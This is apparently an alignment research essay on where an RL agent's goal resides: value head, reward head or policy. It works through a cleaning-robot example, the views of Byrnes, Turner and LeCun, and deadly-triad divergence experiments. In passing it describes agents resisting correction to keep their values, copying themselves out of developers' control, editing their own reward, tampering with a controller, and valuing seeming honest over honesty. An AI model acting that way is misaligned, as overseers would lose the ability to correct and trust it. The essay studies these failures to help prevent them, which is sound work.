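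The last argument is that a badly wrong value head should make an agent incompetent, and an incompetent agent is unlikely to have a rival goal. Suppose the kitchen is five moves away, rewards along the route are 0, and the robot plans one step ahead with γ = 0.9. The values must rise along the route to lead the robot there: 4.7, 5.2, 5.8, 6.5, 7.2 and 8. Neighbouring values differ by less than 1, so random errors of 2 or 3 in each room would outweigh the differences, and the robot would wander or get stuck at a peak created by the errors.

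This works against errors scattered at random, but it fails when bootstrapping has passed one large error at the kitchen back along the route. The six values above are exactly what bootstrapping from an 8 would produce. The true values along the route are all 0, so the errors run from 4.7 to 8, larger than the random errors of 2 or 3 that would make the robot wander. The robot still walks straight to a room where it earns nothing, because each value is consistent with the next. In CoinRun, a platform game, agents trained to collect a coin ran skilfully to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere, so competent behaviour can survive the loss of the intended target.

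An incompetent agent can also be unsafe. A robot that moves at random can still enter the kitchen and get locked in.

### What would count against the view

A table of values can't refute the view that the gap is a prediction error, because any departure from the true values counts as a prediction error, even if it closely tracks the presence of kitchens. Nor can it refute the rival view, because every Q function has an implied reward that someone could call its goal. Telling the two views apart requires evidence of how the values and the agent's behaviour respond to better information.

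One test is to give the agent easily obtained information before it commits to a choice. Suppose the robot has learned in training what empty rooms are worth, and it can see through a window that the kitchen is empty. If its value estimate of 8 is a forecast, the estimate should drop and the robot should go elsewhere. If it keeps choosing kitchens in building after building, while its world model predicts no litter and its reward head outputs 0 for every step ahead, missing information is a weak explanation. A defender could still argue that the value head fails to use what the rest of the network has computed, so this result would weaken the forecast view but not refute it.

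Resistance to correction would be harder to explain as a prediction error. Byrnes expects that an AGI that has its own goals and understands how its motivation works would try to preserve its current values by interfering with the rewards that change them. He compares this to people putting their phone across the room so they won't be tempted to check Facebook. An agent that wants reward, and whose values are only forecasts of it, has no such motive. If it could predict that visiting kitchens would lower its estimate because no reward would come, it would already have reason to lower the estimate. So if an agent understood this and still let less litter get binned in order to keep its high value for kitchens, a mistaken forecast would no longer explain its behavior.

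## The view that the value head is the agent's goal

The rival view builds on Byrnes's point that his planner ranks outcomes by the current value function. If the robot's value function ranks the locked kitchen first, the robot goes there, and it receives the reward of 0 only afterwards. On this view, the value estimate of 8 reflects what the robot wants. The robot still wants kitchens, even if treating the 8 as a bad forecast may explain how it came to want them.

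In the discussion under *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes explained how reward would edit this ranking, which is too complicated for anyone to write down. When the agent does something bad, an automatic routine looks for whatever motivated the action and makes that thing less motivating in future. After many edits the agent might have the right utility function, although Byrnes listed reasons to doubt this.

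An agent built this way does not automatically want reward. An agent that ranked futures by predicted reward would rank wireheading, or holding down its own reward button, near the top. Byrnes's agent would press the button only if its value function happened to rate button-pressing highly, just as, he points out, some people are hedonists and others aren't.

Byrnes bases his view mainly on the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his account of two interacting systems: a learning subsystem, which resembles a network that starts with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and reward signals. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the brain's reward function. People have goals, so if he is right about the brain, learned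 values can serve as goals. But he also thinks the brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, which limits what we can infer from the brain about TD-MPC2 or Dreamer.

### Values attached to concepts

The value function in Byrnes's 2021 threat model takes the world model's latent variables as input, so it can assign a value to anything the agent has a concept of, just as people can like football or the idea that the universe is infinite. The reward function's input is whatever the programmers choose, such as a camera image or the state of a button. It can therefore reward a pattern that the agent has no concept of and so can't plan to produce. The reward function also can't be expected to score ideas like an infinite universe.

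Demski doubted that neural networks would give separate concepts their own values. He thought a single value computed from the network's state was more likely. Byrnes accepted the point and made a weaker claim, that the same camera image could have one value if the agent sees a woman differentiating both sides of an equation and another if it sees her writing funny symbols. The robot example needs only this weaker claim, because the robot's value head can respond to kitchens without storing a separate entry for them.

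Byrnes's case is most persuasive on means and ends. An agent that wants a better microscope, and notices that a smaller laser would help, has to start valuing the laser. Byrnes thinks the human brain's value function has no built-in distinction between what it values as a means and what it values as an end. He imagines a programmer who wants his AGI to do what he wants, and who also badly wants to solve climate change. The AGI should work on climate change only because the programmer wants it to, but it might learn to value the solution for its own sake. An agent could have come to value kitchens for their own sake in the same way. It learned to value them because they contained litter, but that reason isn't part of the value head's output of 8.

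More experience can lower the value of a means that no longer leads to reward, but Byrnes doubts that such updates reliably bring the value function close to the sum of the rewards. Besides the credit assignment failures described earlier, he points to ambiguous rewards. If only detected lies are punished in training, the reward history is equally consistent with a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught. The robot's reward history is consistent with a liking for litter being in the bin, for kitchens, or for the training building.

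Values can also conflict. Byrnes likes candy and likes the idea of staying healthy, so when he isn't hungry he might throw out his candy and make it harder to buy more. An AGI with several learned values could likewise let one suppress the others, and its designers might not be able to predict which one. A change in the agent's concepts could have a similar effect. An AGI that wants to do what its user wants may later learn that people have contradictory wants, and its goal would then no longer have a single meaning. Byrnes warns that this could happen after years of good behaviour.

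### How much of a plan the value head judges

In Byrnes's agent, the value function alone evaluates imagined futures, and he described two ways it might do this. It could evaluate the whole of a long future imagined by the planner, or it could evaluate single states and actions with no lookahead. He thinks people do both. On the first trips to a candy store, someone puts on their shoes because they picture eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips, putting on the shoes has a stored value of its own, and they no longer need to picture the candy.

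Demski objected that a planner that imagines long futures doesn't need a separate value function, because it can add up the rewards. Byrnes replied that the planner would first have to predict those rewards, including difficult ones such as whether a person will be pleased. TD-MPC2's planner uses a predictor of this kind, the reward head, so Byrnes's description fits TD-MPC2 only partly.

The value head acts as the agent's goal to the extent that the leaf value determines which plan the agent chooses. In short-horizon agents with a γ close to 1, the leaf value usually has the most influence on that choice. For example, suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever and the reward and value heads are both accurate. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100, and a three-step planner gets 2.97 from the reward head and 97.03 from the leaf value. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, and the reward head supplies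 2.71. If the planner instead looks thirty steps ahead at γ = 0.99, the reward head supplies about 26 of the 100.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

In a 2022 position paper, the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun gave the clearest example of an agent with a fixed objective and a learned forecast of it. His agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. An intrinsic cost module measures the agent's momentary discomfort as a single number, computed from the current state or a future state that the world model predicts. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for actions that keep intrinsic cost low over the long run.

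LeCun compares the intrinsic cost module's output to pain, pleasure and hunger. He compares the critic's output to fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome. A robot's intrinsic cost could rise with a low battery, extreme heat or an overloaded joint, and fall when the robot stands up, encounters something new or detects that people nearby are happy. Another component, the configurator, can adjust the module for different tasks, but the module itself must not learn. LeCun makes it immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

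This anchoring is stronger than Dreamer's, since nothing the agent experiences can change how the module computes its cost. The agent can also use the module in planning by applying it to predicted states, whereas the reward function in Byrnes's agent scores only what has already happened. But in planning, the module covers only the states that the world model predicts. Beyond them, the agent relies on the critic, which changes with experience.

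### Two places where generalization can fail

LeCun presented the design as a path to AI that people can control and steer. Byrnes replied in 2023 that it might be, but only if someone first solved the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost module. LeCun's paper mentions social drives only in short phrases, so Byrnes filled in a procedure. Human raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a person is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A weighted average of these ratings, with pain counted negatively, gives each frame a single score. The designers use supervised learning to train a network to predict that score, then freeze the network and put it in the module.

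The frozen network is very close to an anchored reward head, and it is the first place where generalization can fail, because the agent will see frames that the raters never scored. In Byrnes's example, the AI finds that films of happy people score well, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings, it discovers that certain textures score far higher. Freezing the network doesn't correct this mistake, because the network keeps giving those textures high scores.

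The second is the critic, which learns from the intrinsic costs the agent has met so far and must estimate the costs of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Its estimates can be wrong even if the frozen network scores every frame correctly.

The planner's search makes both problems worse. An AI that can invent technology can choose from an enormous range of plans, and it picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. If the critic wrongly gives a strange plan a very low cost, the search will tend to find that plan. Byrnes adds that the AI would regard the plan as a clever solution, while its designers would see the plan as exploiting an error. Researchers have measured this kind of selection in much simpler agents.

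A correct reward head rules out the first failure but not the second, which occurs in the locked kitchen. The two failures also produce different residuals. Suppose the reward head wrongly outputs 1 whenever the robot looks at a poster of a full bin. If the robot looks at the poster forever with γ = 0.9, its value head learns to output 10, and the residual is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the heads agree even though both are wrong. In the kitchen the residual is −0.8, so comparing the heads can at least show that there is an error.

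Byrnes connects these failures with outer alignment (whether the reward matches what the designers intended) and inner alignment (whether the agent's evaluation of a plan matches the reward it will bring). He doesn't think designers must always solve the two one at a time. With good enough interpretability tools, they could compare the critic directly with their intentions, even if the intrinsic cost were imperfect. He also considers penalising unfamiliar plans, but expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

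The argument is a good reason to expect harmful errors, though a weaker reason to call them goals. Byrnes expects "weird and a-priori-unpredictable motivations", but errors, like the robot's overrating of rooms, amount to a goal only if they favour the same thing across many plans.

### Replies to the argument

The most detailed reply is *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA, the hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the layered world model in LeCun's design, but the post uses the name for the whole agent. The post proposes an "Altruism Controller" that records how much the social and self-interested parts of the cost usually contribute to different kinds of plans. A robot's plan to open a cabinet and find a knife will normally depend mostly on saving power and gathering information, while a plan for the whole day should depend much more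 on whether people end up happy. If a plan is unusually self-interested for its context, or the context is completely new, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigures the network that proposes actions.

The controller's check for new contexts might stop the robot before it enters the kitchen, but its check on the balance of motives wouldn't. If the critic overrates a plan's benefits to people, the plan looks more altruistic than usual and passes that check. The post acknowledges that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the robot could tamper with it.

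To address the critic's errors on new plans, the post suggests relying more on scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and continually bringing people and AIs into agreement on those models. Extra critic modules would judge whether each plan shows sound epistemology, ethics, physics, psychology and so on. The post admits that people disagree about these disciplines, that the work would resemble a Manhattan Project, and that a network might not be able to learn the disciplines by imitation. A commenter, most likely Byrnes, answered that he couldn't picture the code, even if only one person's opinions counted. Each extra module is also another learned judge that can be wrong about unfamiliar plans, and the planner would now search for plans that satisfy all of them. Satisfying them all is harder than satisfying one critic, but only if the modules don't share the same blind spots.

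The H-JEPA post's author made a separate argument about speed in the discussion of Byrnes's reply. Another commenter had pointed out that the intrinsic cost module probably reads the world model's latent variables, and Byrnes wondered how a module that never changes could work with variables that keep changing. The author answered that "immutable" just means learning very slowly. If the upper levels of the world model also changed slowly, the critics, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the AI could keep up with them. The author thought those levels might have to stay nearly constant over any five-year period.

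Slow updating would help with drift, in which a cost module stops interpreting its inputs correctly. The kitchen error involves no drift, since the robot's value head could be frozen for five years and still output 8 the first time the robot encounters a locked kitchen. Slow updating would give overseers more time to find the error if they thought to test locked kitchens, but the error would also take longer to correct if the critic learned slowly too. Slow updating also conflicts with Byrnes's expectation that a useful AGI has to pick up new ideas constantly.

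Another commenter questioned the labels, arguing that the actor and critic may each develop their own models and planning abilities, and that the actor's values need not match the critic's output. Byrnes replied that he could rename every component and still describe, step by step, how the algorithm would produce a harmful plan. This defends his account of the danger, but it doesn't show that the goal is in the critic, because he assumes that the planner does what the critic rates highly.

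### Byrnes's position in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes restated his view in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a response to the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They had proposed agents whose reward comes from a network that combines real-world measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would adjust the mix. Byrnes objected that an AI could raise this reward by forcing the user to exercise. Even with a good reward function, he argued, the planner's learned values would drift away from the reward in unfamiliar situations, and an agent that makes inventive plans constantly creates such situations. He allowed that errors in the reward and errors in the values might cancel out, but saw no reason to expect it.

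Byrnes's clearest example of values overriding reward is that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be rewarding, but their value function rates it as bad, and they act on that rating. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine such as naltrexone, which he describes as essentially editing the reward function to agree with the value function.

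The example is not decisive, because addiction also brings years of misery, so a person who refuses the drug may be forecasting their total reward correctly. Byrnes would have stronger support if someone refused a drug that they expected to make their whole life more rewarding, since expected reward would then be a reason to take it.

In the discussion under the 2025 post, Byrnes narrowed the problem. He said that new rewards keep arriving with continuous learning, so how values generalise from past rewards matters mainly for actions the agent can't undo and states it deliberately avoids. The locked kitchen is an example of the first, and so are an agent's plans to copy itself out of its developers' control or to edit its own reward function. This brings him close to the forecast view on ordinary, recoverable mistakes. The two views still differ on cases where correction comes too late or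 the agent prevents it.

A commenter there argued that a simple value function probably can't plan well enough to do anything very powerful, so what matters is which goal a later, stronger optimisation process takes from it. If so, today's value head would be an early influence on the agent's goal rather than the goal itself.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that badly specified rewards will again cause serious failures in future AI, because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. He names goal misgeneralization as the other main failure. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes reward as sculpting the agent's desires when it updates the value function.

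If reward sculpts desires, designers could also stop that process early. If the reward function has a flaw that the agent hasn't yet learned to exploit, more training would bring the agent's values closer to the flawed reward, so a gap between them could be worth keeping. Byrnes considers this option in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), but doubts that it would work for an AI rewarded with human approval. Seeming honest affects people's reactions right away, so he expects an AI to learn to value seeming honest before it learns to value honesty. The AI would already have the wrong value by the time anyone stopped the updates.

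The 2026 notes still treat the reward function as the most important thing for designers to get right, but they look for rewards that would produce values that extend beyond the reward itself. Byrnes describes an "Approval Reward", which people get from thinking that someone they admire feels good about them. It can grow into pride in being honest even when nobody is watching. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never approve of anything. Judged strictly as a forecast of approval, that concern is an error, but Byrnes hopes to create values of this kind.

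He isn't sure that such values would last in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. He wrote a dialogue with himself in which one side argues that niceness needs an occasional real chance of getting caught, and the other argues that pride in one's character doesn't depend on that risk. He concludes that these values can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. He would prefer to make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding, hoping it will come to take pride in being honest and clear with others. He calls the mechanism convoluted and says he has no great plan for controlling an AGI's motivations.

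## The view that the policy, not the value head, carries the goal

The earlier views identify the robot's goal by comparing its two heads. On the third view, the goal is whatever the robot's policy steers towards across many situations, because the policy, rather than either head, picks the actions. In some agents it does so without any input from the value head. Suppose the robot's policy is a network that turns a camera image directly into a motor command. If an engineer replaces the value head after training with one that has random weights, the estimate for the locked kitchen might change from 8 to −3, but the robot will walk in exactly as before. On this view, the original estimate of 8 is at most a clue to how the policy came to steer as it does.

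### What reward does to a policy

The best-known argument for this view comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers, by which he means agents that reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. His reason is that reward changes the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to run again in similar situations.

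In one of his examples, which is close to the cleaning robot, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments its policy is processing the trash and the can, so the updates strengthen computations such as "if trash is in the centre of view, grab it". Later the AI works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the AI press it more often in future, but the AI has no motive to do so because no past update strengthened a computation aimed at the button.

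Reinforcement learning theory includes guarantees that an agent will converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would pass its high value back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. But an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This is the missing-successor problem again, since the agent never collects the experience that would correct its value estimates.

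Training can select agents for high reward without making them care about reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, and produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner points out that if the goal in training is also the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, the robot's training selected as strongly for going to kitchens as for binning litter.

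Turner's argument is about reward, but it extends to the value head in agents whose value estimates only help set the size of policy updates. In those agents both heads are training signals, and the policy's goal may match neither. The argument is weaker for agents that plan. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods without a world model, which adjust the policy directly. He expects similar conclusions for tree search with a neural network scoring the leaves, but thinks the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search at run time.

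In December 2025 he also withdrew a supporting argument, that early in training an agent has no concept of reward and so can't learn to seek it. Language models already have that concept when reinforcement learning begins.

### What researchers select for

In the main reply to Turner, the pseudonymous writer Max H accepted in 2023 that running a trained policy doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize reward. But he argued that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that do, within limits on computing power and data. He guessed that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the maze policies alignment researchers had studied, because Dreamer's designers had worked harder at building maximizers.

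This explains why agents keep getting better at obtaining reward, but it doesn't show that they pursue it. Turner's point about red objects applies to researchers' choices too. If every test building has litter in its kitchens, ten years of rising benchmark scores could produce robots that are very good at reaching kitchens. The reply is stronger when researchers test in buildings where the litter isn't always in the kitchens.

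Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) gives a more careful version of the selection argument. It predicts that AIs will have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes in deployment. A robot that cleans because it cares about litter and one that cleans because it cares about kitchens would pass the same training.

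Max H also doubted that any current system has values. If he is right, "goal" in all three views is only shorthand for a pattern in the agent's behavior.

### Routes from the value head to behaviour

Whether a wrong value estimate can affect what the robot does depends on the algorithm. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a policy and a value head together. For each recorded action, it computes an advantage, an estimate of how much better that action was than the policy's average in the same state. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the one-step version, the advantage is the Bellman residual.

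For example, the hall might have V = 5 and lead to a kitchen with V = 8 and a storeroom with V = 2. If neither move earns a reward and γ = 0.9, the advantage is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 for entering the kitchen and 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 for entering the storeroom. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the kitchen, even if both rooms are empty.

If PPO used complete recorded returns, both advantages would be 0 − 5 = −5 and the wrong values would create no preference on average. Subtracting the same number for every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. But PPO usually blends recorded rewards with value estimates, so some of the error can affect the policy update.

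The developers can discard the value head once training ends. If the robot first meets a state after training, the value head's error about that state never affected any training update. The locked kitchen is such a state, so the value estimate of 8 has no effect on a PPO robot's behaviour. If the robot walks in anyway, the cause is how its policy generalises.

TD3, a method for continuous control, uses the value head more directly. It adjusts the actor to raise Q(s, π(s)), the estimated value of the action the actor would choose. If the recorded grips used forces of 2 to 4 and the Q head wrongly assigns higher values to forces above 4, training pushes the actor towards a force that the robot never tried. Dreamer's actor learns to raise the returns of imagined sequences, and each return includes value estimates. Those sequences can contain states missing from the recordings, so a wrong value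 can shape the actor before the robot encounters one. In both methods, the deployed agent can run its actor without the value head.

MuZero and TD-MPC2 use the value head at every decision. A wrong value for a completely new state can therefore change the next action, and replacing the value head with a random one would too. If planning were switched off and the policy network acted alone, the value head would lose this influence.

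| Agent | Value head's role in training | Value head's role in deployment | When a wrong value can still affect behaviour after training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Helps set the size and direction of policy updates | None | Only through habits the policy has already learned |
| TD3 | Provides the score that the actor learns to raise | None | Only through learned habits, including untried actions that the critic overrated |
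| Dreamer | Contributes to the imagined returns that the actor learns to raise | None | Only through learned habits, including responses to states the agent only imagined |
| MuZero | Guides the search whose results train the policy | Guides the search before every move | Whenever the search reaches a state with a wrong value |
| TD-MPC2 | Trains the policy that suggests actions to the planner | Scores the end of every candidate plan | Whenever a candidate plan ends in a state with a wrong value |

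The table assumes that learning stops at deployment. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that after a training cut-off, an agent only optimizes its actions, while training continues to shape a continual learner as it acts. If the PPO robot kept learning in the new building, the kitchen's value estimate of 8 would influence the policy again. Walking from a hall with V = 5 into the locked kitchen would have a one-step advantage of 2.2, so the update would reinforce entering even though the robot earned no reward.

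The third view is therefore strongest for a PPO agent with frozen weights. It is weakest for TD-MPC2, where a planner chooses actions partly by using the value head's estimates. In TD3 and Dreamer, the actor carries the goal after training, but the value head helped train it.

### Goals stored in the world model

Another objection places the goal outside both the value head and a simple policy network. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes counts an agent as inner aligned if its value function's estimates of plans match the reward those plans eventually produce. Simon Skade, who comments as Towards_Keeperhood, argued that an agent could meet this definition and still be dangerous.

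Skade first imagined a second planner with its own goals arising inside the component that generates the agent's thoughts. If this planner were smarter than the value function, it could present harmful plans in a form that the value function rated highly. Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, answered that this was unlikely because programmers would probably design the world model to search only over plausible models of the world, not over arbitrary programs, which could include planning agents. He added that searching over arbitrary programs would be a very inefficient way to produce a planner and critic, since the programmers had already built both into the agent. He considers the central danger to be that the built-in planner carries out a harmful plan that the built-in critic rates highly.

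Skade's later version needs no hidden planner. He suggested that a simple value function may be much worse than the world model at predicting which abstract plans will work. Suppose the agent finds that asking "what are my goals here?" leads to better plans, so its value function assigns that question a high value. The agent then finds that the world model's explicit estimates of success predict later results better than its own first reactions do. Over many updates, the value function learns to reproduce those estimates. By then the agent is optimizing a goal stored as a belief in its world model.

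The stored goal can also differ from the values that first supported it. In Skade's example, people don't feel that saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one, although an explicit calculation may give that result. Someone who follows the calculation will choose different projects from someone who follows the feeling.

Byrnes replied that the world model and the value function do different jobs. When he thinks of picking a cabinet lock to get candy, his world model predicts whether the plan will work, and his value function adds up good and bad associations with parts of the thought, such as eating candy or having to stand up. A concept like "my utility" motivates him only if past rewards have given it a positive value. For example, defining his utility as the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons wouldn't motivate him to start working on shirts.

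Skade accepted that people probably stay motivated on long projects because they see the work as socially admirable. He still held that people choose between two such projects using the world model's estimates, and that these choices add up to the long-range results.

Skade and Byrnes also disagreed about what happens after training. Skade had suggested that a person trained to enjoy productive thinking could apply it to almost any goal. Byrnes objected that the value function never stops learning. For example, a depressed person who puts on jazz and doesn't enjoy it learns not to bother next time. Skade conceded that this made his suggestion unrealistic. But his concession depends on continual learning, because a frozen value head that had come to rely on the world model's estimates would keep relying on them.

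For the cleaning robot, Skade's mechanism would require a world model with a belief such as "my job is to tidy kitchens" and a value head that rates plans by how well they fit that belief. Correcting the belief would then change the robot's behaviour without changing the value head's weights. TD-MPC2 has no explicit step for reasoning about its goals, and neither Skade nor Byrnes offered an experiment. The objection matters mainly for future agents that can reflect on themselves, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also says that its selection argument leaves out reflection.

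### Where the three views part

The choice between the three views turns on four factual questions.

1. Does bootstrapping cause the gap between the heads? If training on complete returns or supplying the missing transitions closes it, the 8 looks like a bad forecast. If the gap remains because every training kitchen had litter, better targets won't be enough, and the value head may have learned to track kitchens.

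2. Do agents seek out their own value errors? An agent that plans with its value head, or trains its actor to raise the estimates, should favour overrated states. A PPO agent with frozen weights has no such mechanism after training, so any attraction to those states must come from its policy.

3. Do the errors form coherent goals? Scattered errors fit the forecast view. Errors that favour kitchens everywhere fit the view that the value head holds the goal, provided that editing the values also changes where the robot goes. A policy that consistently heads somewhere else would support the third view, and a test with a permeable wall in CoinRun looked for exactly this kind of split.

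4. Can the reward head catch the errors? In TD-MPC2, a longer lookahead or a check on the residual might stop the robot before it enters the kitchen. In a PPO robot with frozen weights, correcting the value head would change nothing, so the reward head would have to check the policy's actions directly.

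## Does bootstrapping cause the gap?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that bootstrapping caused the robot's estimate of 8. If it did, value heads trained on complete returns should cope much better with unfamiliar states. Bootstrapping can produce enormous value errors even when the rewards are perfectly accurate, and it seems to weaken generalisation between states. But value networks trained on the final results of games have also badly misjudged unfamiliar positions.

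### Divergence with two states

The smallest example of runaway values, adapted from one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), has two states and a single adjustable weight, w. The value head outputs w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2 and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

Suppose training uses only the step from state 1 to state 2. The target for state 1 is 0 + γ × 2w, so the residual is 2γw − w. With a learning rate of α, the update is

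w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update moves V(1) towards its target, but the two states share w, so the target rises 1.8 times as far as V(1) does.

A reward head that correctly outputs 0 everywhere can't prevent this. Unlike in the missing-successor case, only w = 0 gives a residual of zero, but training moves w away from 0. The residual, 0.8w, grows with the error, so this failure is easy to detect.

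Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination behind it the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation means that states share weights instead of each having its own entry in a table. Off-policy data contains states in different proportions from those the policy would produce. Starting from w = 1, removing any one of the three stops the growth:

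- With a table, V(2) stays at its initial 2 and V(1) settles at 1.8. Both values are wrong, but neither grows without limit.
- With complete returns as targets, the target for state 1 is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- With data that also covers what happens after state 2, the extra updates can pull w back down.

In the last case, state 2 ends the episode with a reward of 0. That step has a target of 0 and an error of −2w. Because V(2) changes by 2 for each unit of w, the update adds −4αw to w. Applying both updates together multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 4) = 0.68, so after ten rounds 2% of the original error remains.

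The result changes if state 2 leads back to itself, as the locked kitchen does. Its target is then 0.9 × 2w, and its update changes w by −0.4αw, which is too small to offset the increase from state 1. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.04, so the values still diverge even though the data now covers every transition. Preventing this takes more than two updates of state 2 for each update of state 1. An agent that learned from its own path would make enough of them, because it would enter state 2 once and then stay there for many steps.

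Baird (1995) had already published a larger counterexample. In the current textbook version, seven states share eight weights. These weights can represent the correct values exactly, but the estimates still diverge. Baird also proposed Bellman residual minimisation as a remedy. In the two-state example, this method multiplies w by 0.936 per update, so w converges. However, the method has the drawback that Fujimoto and colleagues measured.

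### Soft divergence in deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a Q-value for every action from the images on a game's screen. It has all three parts of the triad because it bootstraps, uses a neural network and trains on stored experience from older policies. It still learned to play many Atari games well. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues varied each part of the triad in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018).

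They trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games, running each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game. The settings covered four network sizes, four kinds of bootstrapped target, and targets that added up 1, 3 or 10 rewards before bootstrapping. They also varied prioritised replay, which trains more often on transitions with large residuals and so makes the data more off-policy.

The games' rewards were clipped between −1 and 1, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. The researchers called any run in which an estimate went beyond that limit a case of soft divergence.

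No run produced values that grew without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, which uses one network both to choose the next action and to estimate its value. The rates were lowest for the two variants that estimated this value with a slowly updated target network. Another variant, with a rate of 33%, used the target network only to choose the action, which reduces overestimation, but its target still changed with every update. The slowly updated target and the reduced overestimation therefore each seem to help.

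The other settings had these effects on ordinary Q-learning:

| Change in setting | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| 1-step targets to 10-step targets | 94% | 21% |
| Small network to larger network | 53% | 67% |
| Uniform replay to strong prioritisation | 52% | 77% |

The most direct evidence that bootstrapping causes the gap comes from longer targets. Most of the soft divergence disappeared with ten-step targets, even though at γ = 0.99 they reduce the weight on the bootstrapped estimate only from 0.99, its value for one-step targets, to 0.90.

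Larger networks diverged more often under Q-learning, although they also achieved the best scores. This surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. With double Q-learning, which chooses the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network, the divergence rate stayed around 10% at every network size. Strong prioritisation raised double Q-learning's rate from 2% to 23%, so the choice of data can still increase divergence when the target is fixed.

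Many runs recovered by themselves, with estimates often rising above a million and then falling back below 100. Values also shoot up and then converge to 0 in a modified two-state example, where they are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and training can adjust both w and u. An extra adjustable weight can thus let a network recover from an error that would keep growing in a simpler value function.

Runs with impossible values generally scored worse, but some Q-learning agents with estimates near 1,000 still played reasonably well. This was probably because the ranking of actions by value stayed roughly right. A value head can be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing what the agent does.

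Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating two value functions instead of one*, instead trained a Q network towards targets computed from a separate V network, so that the Q network no longer learned directly from its own estimates. On the racing game Enduro, DQN's estimates kept rising further above the returns that trained agents obtained. The new method's off-policy version also ended with estimates that were too high, but they levelled off. Performance dropped sharply when the V and Q outputs shared all their hidden layers, so the benefit depended on giving each estimate some weights of its own.

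Soft divergence is a narrow test because it detects only impossible values. In the robot's world, where a step earns at most 1 and γ is 0.9, any value up to 10 is possible, so the estimate of 8 for the locked kitchen would pass. The Atari experiments also measured values in the games the agents were training on, so they don't show how those values would generalise to new games.

### Target networks and normalisation

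A target network slows divergence in the two-state example but doesn't prevent it. While the target network holds a copy of the old weight, w⁻, fixed, training moves w towards 1.8w⁻. Refreshing the copy with the new weight then makes the next target 1.8 times as large again. After ten refreshes with full training in between, a weight of 1 grows to about 357.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states the general point as a proposition about value learning with a target network, a copy of the value network that is refreshed periodically. If each round of training finishes before the copy is refreshed, the procedure becomes a series of regressions, each fitted to the previous round's values. The copy smooths the updates but doesn't change where they lead. They lead to a stable solution when the value function is linear and the data come from running the policy itself, but there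 may be no such guarantee with off-policy data.

Other results are more favourable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Fellows and colleagues proved in 2023 that a target network can stabilise off-policy learning, even in nonlinear networks, if it stays fixed for enough updates. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that this proof needs assumptions about how regular and well conditioned the problem is. The two-state example evidently violates them, since waiting longer between refreshes only brings the multiplier closer to 1.8. The same paper also describes a result in which target networks stabilise linear value functions with more weights than the data requires, again under extra assumptions about the problem.

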